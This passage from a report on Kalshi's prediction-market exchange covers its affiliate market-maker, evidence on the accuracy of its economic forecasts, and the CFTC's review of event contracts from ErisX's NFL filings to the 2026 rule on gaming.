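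In its *Notice of Affiliate Entity Member*, dated 21 September 2021, Kalshi told members that an affiliate, Kalshi Trading LLC, had been trading on the exchange since 28 June. Mansour and Lopes Lara sat on the boards of both companies. The affiliate aimed to make a profit and to support liquidity, mainly by quoting buy and sell prices, and it often accounted for "a substantial portion" of quotes and volume. It had no obligation to keep doing so. In February 2020, CFTC staff had raised the risk that an affiliate could obtain other members' confidential information. Kalshi promised strict barriers to prevent this.

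The notice came after staff told Kalshi that it had to amend a rule before an affiliate could trade. Kalshi ordered the affiliate to stop trading. The gap between buying and selling prices then widened, and volume fell in the most liquid contracts. Kalshi's officers declared this an emergency, which let them amend the rule under the CFTC's emergency procedure and allow the affiliate to resume trading.

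The episode shows how much the young market depended on one trader, an affiliate of the exchange. In the summer of 2021, Kalshi's prices were often largely that affiliate's quotes, so they reflected the combined judgement of a crowd less than many people assume prediction market prices do. Other members could still trade against any quote they thought wrong.

### How accurate the prices were

The best evidence on Kalshi's economic forecasts comes from Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*. They used Kalshi's trade records to calculate a probability for each possible outcome from the gaps between prices at neighbouring thresholds, as in the GDP example above. They then took the mean, median and mode (the most likely outcome) of each set of probabilities as forecasts. They compared these with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of forecasters taken shortly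 before each release, and with futures on the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the Federal Reserve targets.

The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points, on the day of the release or the Federal Reserve's decision.

| Figure | Comparison forecast | Its error | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | Bloomberg consensus | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
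| Core inflation (without food and energy) | Bloomberg consensus | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment rate | Bloomberg consensus | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | Futures | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's median and mode forecasts beat the consensus on consumer price inflation, but only at the 10 per cent significance level, which is a weak standard. The differences for core inflation and unemployment were small enough that they could be due to chance. About 150 days before a Federal Reserve meeting, Kalshi's errors were very similar to those of professional forecasters in a New York Fed survey. That survey comes out only about every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices change continuously.

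The perfect score on interest rates is less impressive than it looks. Diercks and colleagues trace the difference between Kalshi and futures to one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut, and Kalshi's prices favoured the half-point cut that the Fed chose. Futures prices also reflect an average of the possible outcomes, and Kalshi's own average was no more accurate than futures. Much of the gain therefore comes from Kalshi's separate contracts, which make it possible to identify the likeliest outcome in a way that a single futures price can't.

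The paper also found that outcomes mostly occurred as often as the prices implied, though low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than traders had expected. Part of the reason may be that traders pay extra for protection against bad news, which would push the prices of bad outcomes above their true probabilities.

These results are very limited evidence about Kalshi's first contracts. Kalshi listed contracts on monthly inflation, unemployment and GDP in the summer of 2021, but the accuracy tests start in 2022. The inflation test uses the year-on-year rate, and Kalshi's first contract on that rate dates from November 2022. The paper does not score the quarterly GDP contracts, and it leaves out contracts on weather, Covid-19, legislation and albums. Diercks and colleagues cite a 2025 working paper by Burgi, Deng and Whelan, which examined the full range of Kalshi's markets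 and found them valuable for forecasting nearly all events. But the trading in that working paper mostly took place after the market had grown, so it cannot show how good the prices were in the summer of 2021.

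## How CFTC staff reviewed the contracts and what they could stop

Kalshi could list a contract one business day after certifying it, so the CFTC had to object quickly or wait until trading had begun. Another exchange, ErisX, was the first to test the agency's powers in this period, when it tried to list contracts on American football six weeks after Kalshi's designation.

### The football contracts of ErisX

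In mid-December 2020 ErisX certified three contracts on National Football League games. The contracts matched bookmakers' standard bets: which team would win, whether the favourite would win by more than a set margin, and how many points the teams would score in total. Only certain large traders with a commercial connection to the games could trade them.

ErisX argued that bookmakers needed the contracts as a hedge. Suppose customers stake $1 million on one team and $700,000 on the other at even odds, with no margin for the bookmaker. The bookmaker loses $300,000 if the more popular team wins and gains $300,000 if that team loses. It could break even either way by buying 600,000 contracts at 50 cents each that pay $1 if the popular team wins. ErisX also claimed that stadium owners and vendors could hedge against the smaller crowds that follow a bad season.

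On 23 December the Commission told ErisX that the contracts might involve gaming or unlawful activity. It opened a 90-day review under Regulation 40.11 and asked ErisX not to list the contracts in the meantime. The CFTC (2020) invited public comments until 28 January and received 25 letters. ErisX withdrew the contracts on 22 March 2021, a day before the review was due to end.

Three days later Commissioner Brian Quintenz disclosed that staff had drafted an order prohibiting the ErisX NFL contracts. The agency had kept its deliberations private, and the Federalist Society's *A Conversation with Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz* credits him with "blowing the whistle" on the process. In *Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz on ErisX RSBIX NFL Contracts*, Quintenz (2021) pointed out that several states had legalised sports betting since the Supreme Court struck down a federal restriction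 in 2018, so bookmakers there were now lawful businesses with risks to hedge. He called the draft order arbitrary and would have voted against it. He also thought the special rule itself was unconstitutional because it gave Congress's lawmaking power to an agency.

In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Related to Review of ErisX Certification*, Berkovitz (2021) opposed the ErisX filing. He agreed that exchanges should be able to list sports contracts designed to hedge commercial risks, including those of bookmakers. But he found that ErisX had given too little evidence that anyone would use its contracts for hedging, and that shutting out the public would breach a core principle.

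Both commissioners therefore accepted that a football contract could be lawful. They disagreed about how much an exchange had to prove and whether the CFTC had any power to refuse. ErisX's restriction on who could trade made its hedging argument more believable but also gave Berkovitz one of his two grounds for objecting. Kalshi avoided that objection because it was open to the public, but its hedging argument was easier to challenge because many of its customers would be small speculators.

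Because of the withdrawal, the Commission never issued a final order, and "gaming" remained undefined. Marcus (2021) predicted in *NFL futures contracts and the future of contracts that may involve 'gaming'* that the dispute would return, for sport and for prediction contracts in general.

### What staff and commissioners could each do

The CFTC had four main ways to act on a contract that an exchange had certified. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

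| Tool | Who could use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Staff | The exchange had to show that the contract complied with the law, but could go on trading it |
| Request to withdraw | Staff | None unless the exchange agreed |
| Stay | The Commission | Suspended the listing during certain legal proceedings |
| 90-day review | The Commission | Could end in a ban, but only for subjects covered by the special rule |

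Under Regulation 40.2, only the Commission can order a stay, and it may not delegate that decision to an employee. It can order one only while it is pursuing the exchange for a false certification or petitioning to change the contract's terms. Staff who thought a contract easy to manipulate therefore had to persuade a majority of commissioners to start a case. The Commission could also bring an enforcement action for breach of a core principle.

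A 90-day review was the only one of the four that could end in a ban on public-interest grounds, but trading could continue during it. The Commission had to ask the exchange to suspend the contract, and it acknowledged in its June 2026 proposal that no statute requires an exchange to agree. If the Commission finds the contract contrary to the public interest, people who may already have been trading it for three months lose their positions.

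### Three objections to Kalshi's proposals

Kalshi sent the CFTC its preliminary list of 30 contracts in March 2021, the month ErisX withdrew. The main account of what followed comes from Bloomberg Businessweek's anonymous sources. DMO, whose product review team had about a dozen members, was used to exchanges that created two or three new markets a year, but Kalshi's business required new ones almost every day.

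Staff did not object to contracts on the weather or GDP. Other proposals concerned them, including some on the first list and some that Kalshi submitted later. They were also unsure about the law, particularly whether the Commission could choose to consider the public interest or had to do so for every contract. One source called the whole thing "a mess."

Contracts on Covid-19 numbers struck some officials as gambling on human suffering. Similar objections had ended the Policy Analysis Market, a plan from George W. Bush's presidency to gather intelligence by having security analysts bet on events in the Middle East. But some businesses, such as hotels, had a practical reason to want protection. Bets on disease also differ from bets on terrorism because hardly anyone can change a country's infection rate, while someone who bets on an attack may be able to carry it out.

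The officials' objection also had little basis in the special rule, whose list of subjects does not include disease. The Commission could have added a "similar" activity to the list only by making a new rule, which it had never done as of June 2026. Staff would have needed another legal ground to stop a Covid-19 contract, however distasteful it was.

The Grammys contract raised the question of whether it involved gaming. Staff could not see how a bet on the awards differed from a bet on the New England Patriots to win the Super Bowl, and Senator Lincoln's mention of the Super Bowl in 2010 gave the comparison some support. Staff also struggled to name anyone, except perhaps the singer John Legend, who might need to hedge the prize for best R&B album. But Recording Academy members choose the winners by vote, and without a definition of gaming, staff could not easily show that the word covered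 an awards ceremony as well as a football game.

The argument about hedging was better, but it applies more to the Grammys than to the Super Bowl. In April 2026 Lincoln wrote to the CFTC that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value" because it affects advertising, clothing sales and the hospitality industry. Winning a Grammy can also raise an artist's income, but far fewer businesses depend on the result.

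Staff worried most about cheating. For example, Kalshi had proposed a market on whether the government would list bees as endangered. Staff feared that traders might press officials for advance information, and that officials might bet against the listing and then delay it. Kalshi replied that manipulation and insider trading are risks in any market. It had built a surveillance system and said it would hire people to watch for improper trades. Mansour argued that people already trade on events through options and other instruments that are harder to track, and that Kalshi would make that trading more visible.

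Mansour's argument works well for events like an interest-rate decision, which moves the price of many existing investments, but it is weaker for whether bees are an endangered species. Few shares or options depend much on that question, so Kalshi's market would have created a new way to profit from inside knowledge. Surveillance might catch an official who placed a suspicious trade, but it would be much harder to prove that the official had delayed a decision because of the trade.

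There was also some evidence that traders would try to distort an event market. The academics David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found that an unidentified trader lost $7 million on Intrade, an unlicensed Irish platform, by buying contracts on Mitt Romney before the 2012 presidential election. The trader kept buying after Romney's prospects faded, and Rothschild and Sethi speculated that the aim was to keep up supporters' morale and donations. Kalshi's limit of $25,000 per member made a scheme on that scale impractical, because losing as much on one contract would have taken 280 members. The limit did less to protect a market on bees, where an official could have made a useful profit on a much smaller stake.

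### Why staff lacked the votes

By the summer of 2021 Kalshi was ready to open, but its founders and DMO were still deadlocked. The deadlock cannot have covered every contract, since Kalshi certified dozens of filings in its first seven weeks. Review staff resented spending half their time on an exchange with a tiny share of derivatives trading, and the founders kept lobbying the commissioners.

Tarbert, the former chairman, had left by then, and Quintenz took up the founders' case, arguing that speculation on the kinds of events Kalshi proposed was desirable and that the CFTC had no legal standing to prevent it. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the other commissioners were more cautious but broadly supportive. They also feared that the law was too ambiguous for the agency to defend a ban if Kalshi sued, and the agency had no permanent chairman to take the lead.

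Staff therefore had a majority of commissioners for blocking a contract in only a few cases. Some sources said DMO eventually stopped resisting as new filings arrived almost daily. These sources were describing an argument that staff had lost, so they may have overstated how compliant the commissioners were.

Only a few months earlier, the Commission had seemed ready to ban ErisX's contracts. One likely reason for the difference is that football was close to the examples Lincoln had given in the Senate, so the case for calling it gaming was relatively strong. Also, ErisX's three contracts raised the same issues and could go through one review, while Kalshi's proposals raised different problems and many would have needed a separate case.

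By the end of 2021, three senior DMO officials had left the CFTC, including the head of the division and the head of the product review team. Their departures made it easier for Kalshi to list contracts. But the departures are weak evidence that the dispute drove them out, because senior officials often leave after a change of president.

Quintenz left the CFTC about ten months after Kalshi's designation and joined the company's board in November 2021. He said he was interested in how event contracts could help people hedge and manage risk. He had defended ErisX, a different exchange, on similar grounds that March, so his support for Kalshi was at least consistent with his earlier views. But he joined the board very soon after taking the company's side against the agency's staff, and it is reasonable to ask whether the prospect of such a job influenced him.

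### The filings of November 2021

The CFTC's list of exchange products supports parts of the sources' account. It has 19 Kalshi entries from 1 to 24 November 2021, or about one per working day. Fifteen have the status "Certified", including the contracts on Covid-19 variants and the Grammys, so staff had not kept either subject off the exchange. Another certified contract was on whether Republicans who voted for the infrastructure bill would be punished. Politicians would decide that outcome, which raises much the same problem as the market on bees.

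Kalshi withdrew the other four filings:

- one listed only as "KDOT", on 5 November;
- one on US carbon emissions, on 9 November;
- one on the market share of electric vehicles, also on 9 November;
- one on whether the United States would boycott the 2022 Olympics, on 24 November.

Kalshi certified a similar contract on electric vehicles on 10 November, a day after withdrawing the first. The list doesn't include reasons for the withdrawals, so it isn't evidence that staff forced Kalshi to make them.

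The CFTC's 2026 history of its dealings with prediction markets mentions no formal review of Kalshi's 2021 contracts. If staff did win a few disputes that year, they seem to have done so without a ban under the special rule.

### Election contracts and the 2026 rule

Kalshi's early proposals left out elections. In July 2022 it sought to list contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, and the Commission opened a formal review in August. Kalshi certified a new version in June 2023. That September the Commission prohibited the contracts, saying they involved gaming and activity that was illegal under state law, and Kalshi sued. Commissioners had feared in 2021 that a ban might not survive in court, and in September 2024 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor illegal activity. She did not consider whether they were contrary to the public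 interest. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed to define gaming, set out factors for judging the public interest and delegate some authority to DMO's director. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) accused the agency in September of creating red tape for itself. The CFTC has since approved a final rule, which will take effect 60 days after official publication, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The director may make a recommendation by day 60 of a review if the general counsel agrees, but only the Commission can ban the contract. If the Commission issues no order by day 90, the contract may stay listed, whereas the 2011 regulation required a decision. The new definition of gaming covers recreational activities with established rules and measurable outcomes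 that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. It probably excludes the Grammys, which are decided by a vote.
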